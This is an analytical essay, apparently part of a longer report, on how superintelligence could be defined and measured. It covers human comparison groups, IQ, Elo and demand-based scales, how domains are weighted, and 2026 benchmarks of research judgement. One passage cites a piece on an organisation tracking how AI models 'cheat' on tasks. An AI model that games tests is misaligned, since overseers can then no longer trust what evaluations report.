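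Altman suggested a different comparison on a podcast in late 2025. He complained that nobody had defined AGI properly and said he wanted to do better with superintelligence. His "candidate definition", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already "whooshed by"*, was a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, presented on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), makes a similar comparison. The Decoder gives the paper's definition as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". Goldman (2026), covering the same paper for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, described superintelligence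 as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. That description omits AI assistance and so compares AI with unaided individuals, which is a considerably lower standard.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in a comparison should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. There is a good reason to include tools, which their example of a self-driving car shows. The car's safety should be compared with that of a driver using modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the driver it would replace. By the same reasoning, a company deciding whether to hand its research to a machine should compare the machine with its scientists using AI, as they now do.

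Altman's proposal does not specify which AI the people have. If they have the candidate system itself, they can copy whatever it does, so they lose only if their own contributions make the result worse. Altman seems to have meant something like this, since he mentioned chess, where a human and a computer together were for a time stronger than the computer alone, until the human became a hindrance. If people have the best rival system instead, whether the candidate qualifies depends on which other systems are available. If two laboratories release equally capable systems in the same week, a person using either system can match the other, so neither qualifies, although each would have qualified if its rival had been a year late. Giving people an older AI avoids this result, but someone has to pick a date, as Genewein and colleagues did.

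The three jobs cause a separate difficulty, because a president or chief executive works through thousands of other people, and a machine in the same post would presumably have the same staff. The comparison therefore measures what one leader contributes to an organization, and a machine could win it without being able to replace the organization. It would also be hard to agree on the winner, because voters disagree about how well past presidents did and a country has only one president at a time.

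In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the moving baseline part of a policy proposal, under which AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Altman writes, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures grows and "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, each new system that people adopt could justify a higher limit for the next one. If they don't, growth in human capabilities will hardly raise the limit, because unaided human ability changes slowly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity,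 a score of how well a model predicts text, but someone would still have to decide how a given score compares with people.

### The same system against different people

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on which humans it is compared with. In nearly every field, a hypothetical system produces better work in a week than the best living specialist can. But fifty good specialists working for a few months still do better than the system, and running more copies of it barely helps because they all make the same mistakes. A leading specialist who uses the system and corrects some of those mistakes also does slightly better than the system alone. The table shows only whether the system wins each comparison, and the next section discusses the margin.

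| Compared with | Who uses the comparison | Does the system win? |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Genewein and colleagues, for AGI | Yes |
| Skilled adults at the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | Morris and colleagues, for the levels below ASI | Yes |
| The best individual in each field | Morris and colleagues, for ASI | Yes |
| Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Genewein and colleagues, for ASI | No |
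| All of humanity together | Tegmark, as a case that would certainly count | No |
| The best individual, using this system | Altman, on one reading | No |
| The best individual, using the AI of 2020 | Altman, on another reading | Almost certainly |

The system is an ASI according to Morris and colleagues but falls well short of one according to Genewein and colleagues, several of whom also work at Google DeepMind. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because everyone already knows exactly what the system can do.

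The first five rows run from the easiest standard to the hardest, but the place of people with AI in that order depends on how powerful the AI is. One scientist with the AI of 2020 is much easier to outperform than a whole research field of 2010, while one with a sufficiently powerful AI would be much harder.

### How well anyone has measured the people

Even after choosing a population, AI researchers need to know what its members can do, and they often have little data on this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts to track progress towards AGI "lack robust comparisons to human performance" and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. Whether a model passes human level on a test may therefore depend as much on who happened to take the test as on the model.

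*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, lists what developers should report about human comparisons. They should state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any important differences from the AI's test. Developers who have no human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These details can change what a reader should conclude. If the humans were students with an hour each and no internet access, and the model could search the web, the model's higher score would not show that it outperforms working specialists.

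A claim of superintelligence requires a larger human sample than a claim of lesser ability. Suppose a system beats everyone in a random sample of skilled adults. The sample must contain at least 29 people to show with 95% confidence that the system is above the 90th percentile. If a tenth of the population could beat the system, the chance of drawing 29 people who could not would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. For the 99th percentile, the sample must contain at least 299 people. Establishing that a system outperforms 100% of humans would require testing the whole population, since any smaller sample might omit the one person who could beat it.

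The standard of the best individual is clear in principle but very hard to apply to most kinds of mental work. In chess, championships and ratings identify the best players, who can then play the machine. But nobody knows who is best at running a hospital or drafting a treaty, and that person has probably never taken a test that would allow a comparison with an AI.

### Is a dated population enough?

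A defender of the human yardstick can reply that we only need to choose a fixed reference point, as statisticians do when they measure prices against a base year. The choice of year is arbitrary, but this does no harm as long as everyone uses the same one. Someone could likewise define superintelligence by the best that 20,000 professionals could do in ten years with the tools on sale on 1 January 2010, and that standard would not change over time. Majumdar's own argument gives this reply some support. He holds that claims about general intelligence are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, the measure of performance and the resources allowed, which suggests that they can be meaningful afterwards. Bostrom's second 2014 definition partly fixed the comparison group by naming "the best current human minds", though a reader today has to guess whether "current" still means 2014.

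The reply answers the objection that any comparison with humans must be ill-defined. It does less to make the comparison usable, because a population fixed at a particular date gradually disappears. By 2050 few working scientists will remember doing research without AI, and nobody will be able to assemble a 2010 laboratory to test what it can do. Examiners would have to rely on records of what people of that period achieved and how long it took them. Those records cover the problems people solved but contain little about how close anyone came to solving the others.

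A fixed date also suits some purposes better than others. Forecasters need one, because otherwise two people who predict superintelligence by 2035 may be predicting different things. A fixed date is of little use for judging whether people can keep a system under control, because the system has to be compared with the people who will be controlling it, using the tools they have by then.

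## How far above human ability, and on what scale

"Greatly exceeds" is a claim about distance, so testing it requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. Most scales of human mental ability only rank people, like a list of race finishers without their times. Such a list shows who won, but not whether she won by a stride or by a lap.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses temperature to explain how interval and ratio scales differ. Celsius is an interval scale. A difference of ten degrees means the same anywhere on it, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, so one temperature can also be twice another. Calling a system "far above" human ability requires at least an interval scale, and calling it "ten times better" requires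 a ratio scale.

### Why an IQ of 250 would mean so little

An IQ score is a person's rank within a population, converted into a number. Psychologists give a test to a sample of people and work out what share scored below each result. They then find the point on a bell curve with the same share below it, and label the curve so that the average is 100 and each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15 points. Scales based on rank within a population are called norm-referenced.

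| How rare the score is | Standard deviations above average | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a thousand | 3.09 | 146 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 171 |
| One in eight billion | about 6.3 | about 195 |

IQ scores were designed only to rank people against each other. With roughly eight billion people alive, the highest-ranked person would be expected to score about 195. A machine with an IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 10^23 would reach. That is more than ten trillion times as many people as exist, so a score of 250 doesn't correspond to any rank among living people.

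In practice, the problem starts at much lower scores. If the sample contained 2,000 people, the best of them was one in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Higher scores are valid only if ability keeps following a bell curve beyond the range of the people tested.

Distances further down the scale don't mean much either. The conversion would produce the same bell curve however unevenly the original results were spaced, so the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 145 to 160. The scale also doesn't show how far a machine is above the best person. If the best person in the sample solved 90 puzzles, a machine that solves 91 comes first, and so does a machine that solves 9,000. The percentile levels of Morris and colleagues have the same limit, because their top level is outperforming 100% of people, by any margin.

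### Chess ratings and tic-tac-toe

Chess has a better scale in the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results against other rated players. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, whether the players are beginners or champions.

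The Elo scale extends beyond the best human because machines can play each other. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has held, while lists for chess programs put Stockfish above 3,600. The two sets of ratings are only loosely comparable, since programs earn theirs almost entirely against other programs. Taken at face value, they imply that Carlsen would score less than 2% against Stockfish, or about three draws in a hundred games. "Far above the best human" therefore has a fairly clear meaning in chess, which it lacks in IQ. But Elo ratings require contests with a winner, and most mental work, such as drafting a treaty, isn't a contest.

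Tic-tac-toe has the opposite problem. A player who makes no mistakes never loses, and most adults can learn to play that way. No machine can be far above them, so a definition that demanded a large margin at literally every task would exclude every possible machine. One ladder that AI safety researchers use deals with this by adding a rung for perfect play:

- **Subhuman:** worse than most people.
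- **Par-human:** roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
- **Weakly superhuman:** usually beats anyone, and always beats most people.
- **Strongly superhuman:** beats everyone by a significant margin.
- **Optimal:** nothing could do better.

On this account, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a careful adult playing tic-tac-toe is both par-human and optimal. The scale fixes the definition for domains where optimal performance leaves no room for improvement, but it leaves "significant margin" undefined, so it doesn't specify how far above human ability a system must be in other domains.

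Many serious tasks also have a ceiling, though a higher one. Suppose the best specialists diagnose a disease correctly 97% of the time and a machine does so 99.7% of the time. The machine's lead sounds trivial as a gain of 2.7 percentage points, but large as a tenfold reduction in mistakes. Both descriptions are accurate, and the phrase "greatly exceeds" doesn't specify which to use.

### Twice the gap between the median and the best

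Differences in ability between humans can supply a unit for measuring how far an AI exceeds them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", defines an ASI this way. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the ASI and the best humans must be "2x greater" than the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A formula in the footnotes shows that "2x greater" means twice as large, not three times.

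This is appealing because most people have some sense of how much better the best surgeon or programmer is than an ordinary one, but doubling that gap requires choosing a scale. Suppose the median programmer needs ten hours for a job and the best needs two. The gap is eight hours, so the machine would have to be sixteen hours faster than the best programmer, which is impossible on a two-hour job. If we use ratios instead, the best programmer is five times as fast as the median. Doubling the gap then means applying that ratio twice, so the machine would have to be 25 times as fast as the best programmer and finish in just under five minutes.

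The footnotes choose a different scale, standard deviations, and reach it by a thought experiment:

1. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from the process that produced the relevant population, for example by sampling from "parallel Earths".
2. Find the share of those people who are less able than the AI.
3. Convert that share into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve.

The median is at zero on this scale, and an ASI has to be three times as far from it as the best human (once to reach the best human, and twice more for the margin). In a population of a million, the best human is at about 4.75 standard deviations, so an ASI has to be at about 14.3. In a profession of a thousand, the best human is at 3.09, and an ASI needs only 9.3. The requirement would therefore depend heavily on the size of the profession. The AI Futures Project noticed this and redefined "the median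 professional" as the median among everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if they had all trained professionally for the task.

That makes the comparison more even, but it's still the IQ calculation carried much further. On a bell curve, 14.3 standard deviations is roughly one person in 5 × 10^45. Nobody knows whether ability follows a bell curve that far out, and for some tasks it almost certainly doesn't. No number of parallel Earths is likely to produce someone who can read a thousand books in a minute, so a machine that can do it is ahead of 100% of the imagined people. The bell curve reaches 100% only at infinity, so every machine beyond the limits of human biology would get the same infinite score, whether it was slightly or vastly beyond them.

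The definition was designed to mark a milestone in a forecast, not to assess a particular machine. The group calls its translation from AI research skill into general ability very rough. In the practical version, an AI placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs at a level "qualitatively" twice as far above the best human. The word "qualitatively" suggests that someone would have to estimate this rather than measure it.

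Time is a more familiar measure and already has a ratio scale, so the tenfold lead in speed that Genewein and colleagues ask of an ASI means the same thing in every field. But speed is only part of what people mean by "far above" human ability. Genewein and colleagues also accept a looser usage, in which a system that only matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, with no margin over them, would arguably be a form of ASI.

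Another scale based on time stops working at exactly the point where superintelligence begins. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. On the AI Futures Project's natural reading, a model's "horizon" is the task length beyond which hiring a person would be better. Once a model beats people at tasks of every length, no such length exists and its horizon is infinite. A much better later model would also have an infinite horizon.

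### A margin can be significant and small

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sets the margin statistically. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use.) Chojecki's scale runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, through AAI-4, full AGI, to AAI-5, superintelligence. To reach AAI-5 a system must beat teams of experts on "families" of related tasks, where each attempt gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For each family the margin is

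m = (average score of the AI − average score of the experts) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores, task by task. The AI passes a family if m is at least some threshold published in advance, for example 2. Coverage is the share of families it passes, and this must be at least 0.95. (Strictly, the rule also demands that the AI pass every family, which would make coverage 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder", although his proof that a weaker system can grow into an AAI-5 settles for 95% of the families.)

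The trouble is the √n. Dividing by s / √n, the standard error, shows how confident one can be that there is any difference at all. With more tasks the standard error shrinks, so smaller and smaller differences pass. If s is 0.1, the AI needs these leads to reach a margin of 2:

| Tasks in the family | Smallest average lead that passes |
|---|---|
| 5 (the minimum allowed) | 0.089 |
| 25 | 0.040 |
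| 100 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |

Suppose a machine scores 0.81 on average and the experts score 0.80. With 25 tasks, its margin is 0.5 and it clearly fails. With 400 tasks, its margin is 2 and it passes, although neither the machine nor the experts have changed. Hardly anyone would say that a machine with a lead of 0.01 greatly exceeds human performance.

One of AAI-5's five further conditions comes closer to requiring a distance above human ability. The system's overall index must be two fixed steps above its level at AAI-4. On one version of the step, each divides the shortfall from a perfect score by a constant. If the constant is about 2.7, a system that reached AAI-4 at 0.90 needs about 0.986. Like counting mistakes in the diagnosis example, this treats progress near the ceiling sensibly. But it compares the system with its own earlier score, and the index measures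 superiority to people poorly. Each component of the index is capped at 1, and Chojecki suggests the performance of an expert team as one possible value for that maximum. If an evaluator uses that value, a machine that equals the team and a machine that far exceeds it both score 1 on that component.

Another condition, on innovation, requires the system to keep revising itself or adding new tools. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything but had stopped changing would not be an AAI-5, which seems wrong for a definition of superintelligence.

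The statistical problem is easy to fix. An evaluator could set a minimum lead, such as 0.2, and require enough tasks to be 95% confident that the true lead is at least that large. More testing would then make the verdict more reliable without making the test easier. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum and explain why it counts as "far" on that scoring rule.

### Scales built from the demands of tasks

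These proposals all start from how people perform, whereas Zhou and colleagues start from what test questions demand. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 (none) to 5 and above. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing AI tests. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people (average correlation 0.86).

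To find a model's ability in one dimension, Zhou and colleagues take the questions for which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered the percentage to below 40 but left the ability at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so they call their scales absolute. They intend them as ratio scales with no upper limit, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3.

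If that works, it is what the definition of superintelligence needs. The best human might be at 6 in some dimension and a machine at 12. But the spacing of the levels depends on human performance. Zhou and colleagues wanted a step on one scale to match a step on another, so they adopted a rule of thumb that a question's level is the highest number L for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people would contain someone who answers it correctly. About three people in a thousand could answer a question at level 3, and about three in 100,000 could answer one at level 5. By the same rule, a question that only one living person could answer is at about level 10.4. Level 12, like an IQ of 250, would again be a rank with nobody in it.

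Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, some of whom belong to the first group, make the link to people explicit and try to measure it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They took results from school and reasoning tests and asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. In the fitted results, each step up made success between about 1 and 32 times rarer, depending on the dimension, whereas the rule of thumb implies about ten times rarer in every dimension. Level 5 would mean one person in 34 million for "volume" (roughly, how long a task takes) but one in 3,500 for knowledge. For comprehension, the estimated share of people answering correctly hardly fell as question ratings rose.

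These figures are shaky. The researchers checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 or 4 percentage points, smaller than the error from using the subgroup's results unadjusted. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results, so the adjustment apparently made the estimates worse. Estimating results for the whole world from a few tests is a much larger extrapolation. Still, the original levels were evidently not as evenly spaced as intended.

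Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is circular to grade a scale by human success and then measure humans with it. They reply that people could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure feet and then everything else. This answers the objection, but it doesn't extend the scale past the best human. A foot-long stick can measure a cathedral because it can be laid end to end, and there is no obvious way to do that with questions. Putting ten sums into one question and requiring all ten answers makes success rarer, but as Zhou and colleagues themselves point out, the arithmetic is no more demanding.

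*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) instead uses a scale on which each level is a constant multiple of the one below. Its levels also began from a rough idea of how many people could meet each demand, but the paper does not claim that they match fixed shares of the population, so the scale can continue past the best human. However, its designers chose the distances between levels, and human test results can confirm or correct that spacing only as far up as some humans succeed.

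Above that point the evidence would have to come from machines, as it does with Elo. Zhou and colleagues found that their demand ratings predicted a model's success on unfamiliar kinds of task better than the alternatives they tried. If the same held for questions that no person can answer, the upper levels would have a meaning that doesn't depend on any human sample. Someone would first have to write rubrics for those levels, and then find a way to check ratings of questions too hard for the checkers.

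## In how many domains a system must excel

Even with a perfect scale for every kind of mental work, judging whether a system is superintelligent would require combining many scores into one verdict. The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" does not specify which domains count, how finely to divide them, or how many a superintelligence may fail. These choices matter a great deal for the AI systems of 2026 because their abilities are very uneven, though they would hardly matter for a system equally good at everything.

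### Three domains and two rankings

Suppose there are only three domains, the best human experts score 1 in each, and a score of 2 means twice as good. System A scores 10, 10 and 0.8. System B scores 2 in all three.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System A | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| System B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

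A is far ahead by average score, but B is ahead by minimum score, and only B exceeds the experts everywhere.

Neither the average nor the minimum is obviously the right way to rank systems. An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable if the domains are separate services, because a customer can buy the weak one elsewhere. It is less reasonable if a single job needs all three, since brilliant navigation does not make up for a pilot's poor landings. The minimum ignores every domain except the weakest. A system that scored 1,000, 1,000 and 0.8 would rank below one that scored 0.9 in all three, even though the second is worse than people in every domain.

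Unequal weights don't settle the matter either. A's weighted average stays above B's until the third domain carries about 87% of the weight, but dividing a domain into parts has the same effect as giving it more weight. If someone splits the third domain into 14 specialties and A scores 0.8 in each, A's plain average over the resulting 16 domains is 1.95, just below B's. Medicine, for example, could easily be listed as one domain or as 14 specialties, depending on who makes the list.

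### The argument against a single number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no formula can avoid this kind of arbitrariness. In their example, someone divides all mental work into types, weights each type, measures a system on all of them and combines the results. The formula could guarantee a low total for any system that is hopeless at something important. It might put a system's intelligence at 3.56. But they argue that there will always be another formula that is about as plausible and gives a very different number, and that no further fact about the system would show which formula is correct.

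Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are enormously many of both, and people seem general partly because they choose which ones to list. Their lists rarely include detecting electrical fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in one's head.

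Published rankings of AI models already disagree in this way. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on an index of 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. The index omits government and real estate because Kan and colleagues want to track the domains where they expect the best models to have the most impact. They consider it a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy, as some other indexes do. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which uses different tests, ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Kan and colleagues also describe Astra as bad at software engineering, so giving that domain more weight would presumably lower Astra's rank in their index.

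Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people should abandon the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive against ranking A and B, but it doesn't rule out every definition of superintelligence. B beats the experts in all three domains, so it beats them however the domains are weighted. Weights matter only when a system wins in some domains and loses in others.

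They also doubt that a system like B is likely. They expect that, as long as AI works differently from a brain, it will remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. If they are right, a strict definition would be clear enough but might never apply to anything.

### Majumdar's theorems

One of Majumdar's theorems makes the point about B precise. For any finite list of tasks, a system's lowest weighted average over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. This is because no weighted average can be lower than the lowest score, and putting all the weight on the worst task gives that score. The lowest possible average is therefore 0.8 for A and 2 for B. Being better than the experts under every weighting is the same as being better than them at every task on the list.

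Majumdar concludes more broadly that generality has no definite meaning without a task distribution, which is a list of tasks and how often each one comes up. To prove that a system can be general under one distribution but not another, he takes a system that does well at one task and badly at a second. The system passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. Nobody would use either distribution to test for general intelligence, though. The proof shows that a claim of generality needs a distribution, but not that sensible distributions would lead to different verdicts.

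His framework also allows claims about a restricted class of distributions, so one could require a system to beat the experts under every weighting that gives no domain more than half the weight. A passes this test easily, with an average of at least 5.4, even though it is worse than the experts in the third domain.

Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being general, but his proof supports only a weaker claim. His definition lets a system fail a stated share of tasks. If that share is 5% and a system currently fails 1%, about 4% of the total weight would have to shift onto tasks it fails before it stopped counting as general. That is still a small change, and the mix of tasks in a real economy could easily shift by that much in a few years.

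Requiring success at every task removes the need for weights, but the result then depends on which tasks are listed. Majumdar points out that adding a single badly chosen task can lower a system's worst score. An unrestricted list would include tasks that no program can do, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Comparing machines with people helps a little, because a machine does no worse than people on a task that everyone fails. But a long enough list will also include tasks at which some particular person is unbeatable, such as guessing what his own sister will find funny.

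This is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all". Some exceptions are too trivial to matter, but deciding which ones are trivial means weighting the domains again. Suppose there are 40 domains and a superintelligence may fail two of them. Few people would care if it failed at heraldry and crossword setting, but many would doubt that it was superintelligent if it failed at understanding what people want and noticing its own mistakes.

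### If abilities rise together

The best reply to the weighting problem is that abilities tend to be correlated, so the choice of weights makes little difference. Among people, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found positive correlations between almost all mental tests. Psychologists summarize this pattern as a general factor, or *g*. AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test) also usually do well on others. The research organization Epoch AI relies on this when it combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability.

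Suppose two examiners each choose ten tests and have none in common. If every test has a correlation r with every other, their totals over k tests each will have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten tests each and r = 0.5, the correlation between the examiners' overall scores is 0.91, so they would rank people in nearly the same order even though they disagree completely about what to test. With r = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.53. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations between abilities are often weak, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate intelligences, but most test data on humans count against this view.

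A common factor among AI models would therefore mean that Model X and Model Y usually agree about which system is ahead. It would not show that any system exceeds people in every domain. Imagine three generations of a model:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Second generation | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Third generation (system A) | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |

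The scores in the three domains are perfectly correlated, and any weighting puts the generations in the same order. All three generations are still worse than human experts in the third domain. The pattern gives some reason to expect that a fourth generation would score 20, 20 and 1.6 and so beat people in all three domains. This makes a common factor more useful for forecasting than for defining superintelligence.

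Some evidence suggests that a model can lead an index without matching people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch set for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

A correlation found in one population may also fail to hold for a new kind of system. An IQ score indicates a person's other abilities because those abilities usually occur together in people. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody thinks this alone proves they have general intelligence. The correlation among AI benchmarks could come largely from newer models having more computing power and training data than older ones. If so, a developer could break it by training a model heavily on a few skills.

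### Famous proofs and ordinary research judgement

AI systems in late 2026 roughly resemble system A. In November 2026, AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came via Anthropic's model Claude and is in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If mathematics were the only domain that counted, there would be a good case for calling these systems superintelligent.

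AI models do much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

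Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would often score 5 percentage points above or below 50%, so small differences between the models may be luck. A commenter on the forum page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very little text for reasoning and could not search the web. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers' own estimated agreement was only 53%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose two proposals answered different questions.

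The test also cannot show that a model is far above human ability, because it measures agreement with the researchers. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The low scores probably still reveal a weakness, since a model with excellent judgement would presumably agree with confident experts more often than chance.

Research judgement may not be a single domain, either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. A separate AI wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. A model has twice an expert's "taste" if it reaches the same result with half as much experimental computing. Across eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, beat a baseline of the best human attempt at each task, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence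 interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Models did less well in a third test. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models to write research proposals using only literature published before a 2025 cut-off, and compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete methods.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best models compared with researchers |
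|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | Choose between two safety proposals | Worse |
| *IdeaTaste* | Propose what to work on and how | Worse |
| *TasteVal* | Design and interpret experiments on a given problem | Better |

Someone who counts "research judgement" as one domain has to combine these results into one, while someone who counts three domains can record one win and two losses. They agree about what the models did but would give different answers about the share of domains in which AI exceeds human ability.

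Performance is also uneven outside research. Leading models can now do passable work on about a fifth of the freelance jobs in one collection, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Such a model could count as superhuman on an average that gives enough weight to mathematics, but it clearly fails any definition that requires it to exceed human experts in virtually every domain.

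### Whether folding laundry is a mental task

Many definitions count only "cognitive" tasks, which considerably shortens the list of domains. These definitions leave out running, lifting and perhaps surgery. The usual reason is that intelligence is a property of the mind rather than the body. A physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, and it would be odd to deny that a machine was superintelligent just because it had no arms.

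But much of what people do with their bodies is hard because of the control it requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that making out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, and say that grasping with five fingers requires intelligence too. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a huge part of most people's mental life. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly object that the phrase "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude locomotion. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is comparatively easy. People have the opposite impression because evolution made them so good at walking that they hardly notice how difficult it is.

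One could separate control from strength by letting a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person folds laundry well with it and the AI does not, the AI lacks skill rather than adequate hardware, though this would not settle whether the skill is "cognitive". How domains are counted matters for today's systems. A machine that is bad at controlling movement might still excel in "virtually all" domains if movement control is one domain among forty, but not if vision, grasping, balance and manual crafts each count separately.

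### Speed of learning in place of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose dropping the requirement of generality. They argue that people are not general either, since evolution specialized them for a narrow range of tasks, and that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only by comparison with other people. They also argue that a machine with limited resources will do better by specializing, so different AIs should predict protein structures and fold laundry. In place of AGI they suggest "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns something new.

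Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already rejected the claim about people, arguing that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their answer seems right for defining superintelligence, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable. This kind of generality therefore does not distinguish a superintelligence from a laptop.

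Measuring how quickly a machine learns takes into account the skills it could soon acquire. A machine that knows no law today but could surpass every lawyer by this evening would fail a test of present legal skills, even though people who needed a lawyer could use it within hours. Examiners who measure learning can also test a sample of unfamiliar tasks and see how quickly the machine improves, instead of testing every skill on an endless list.

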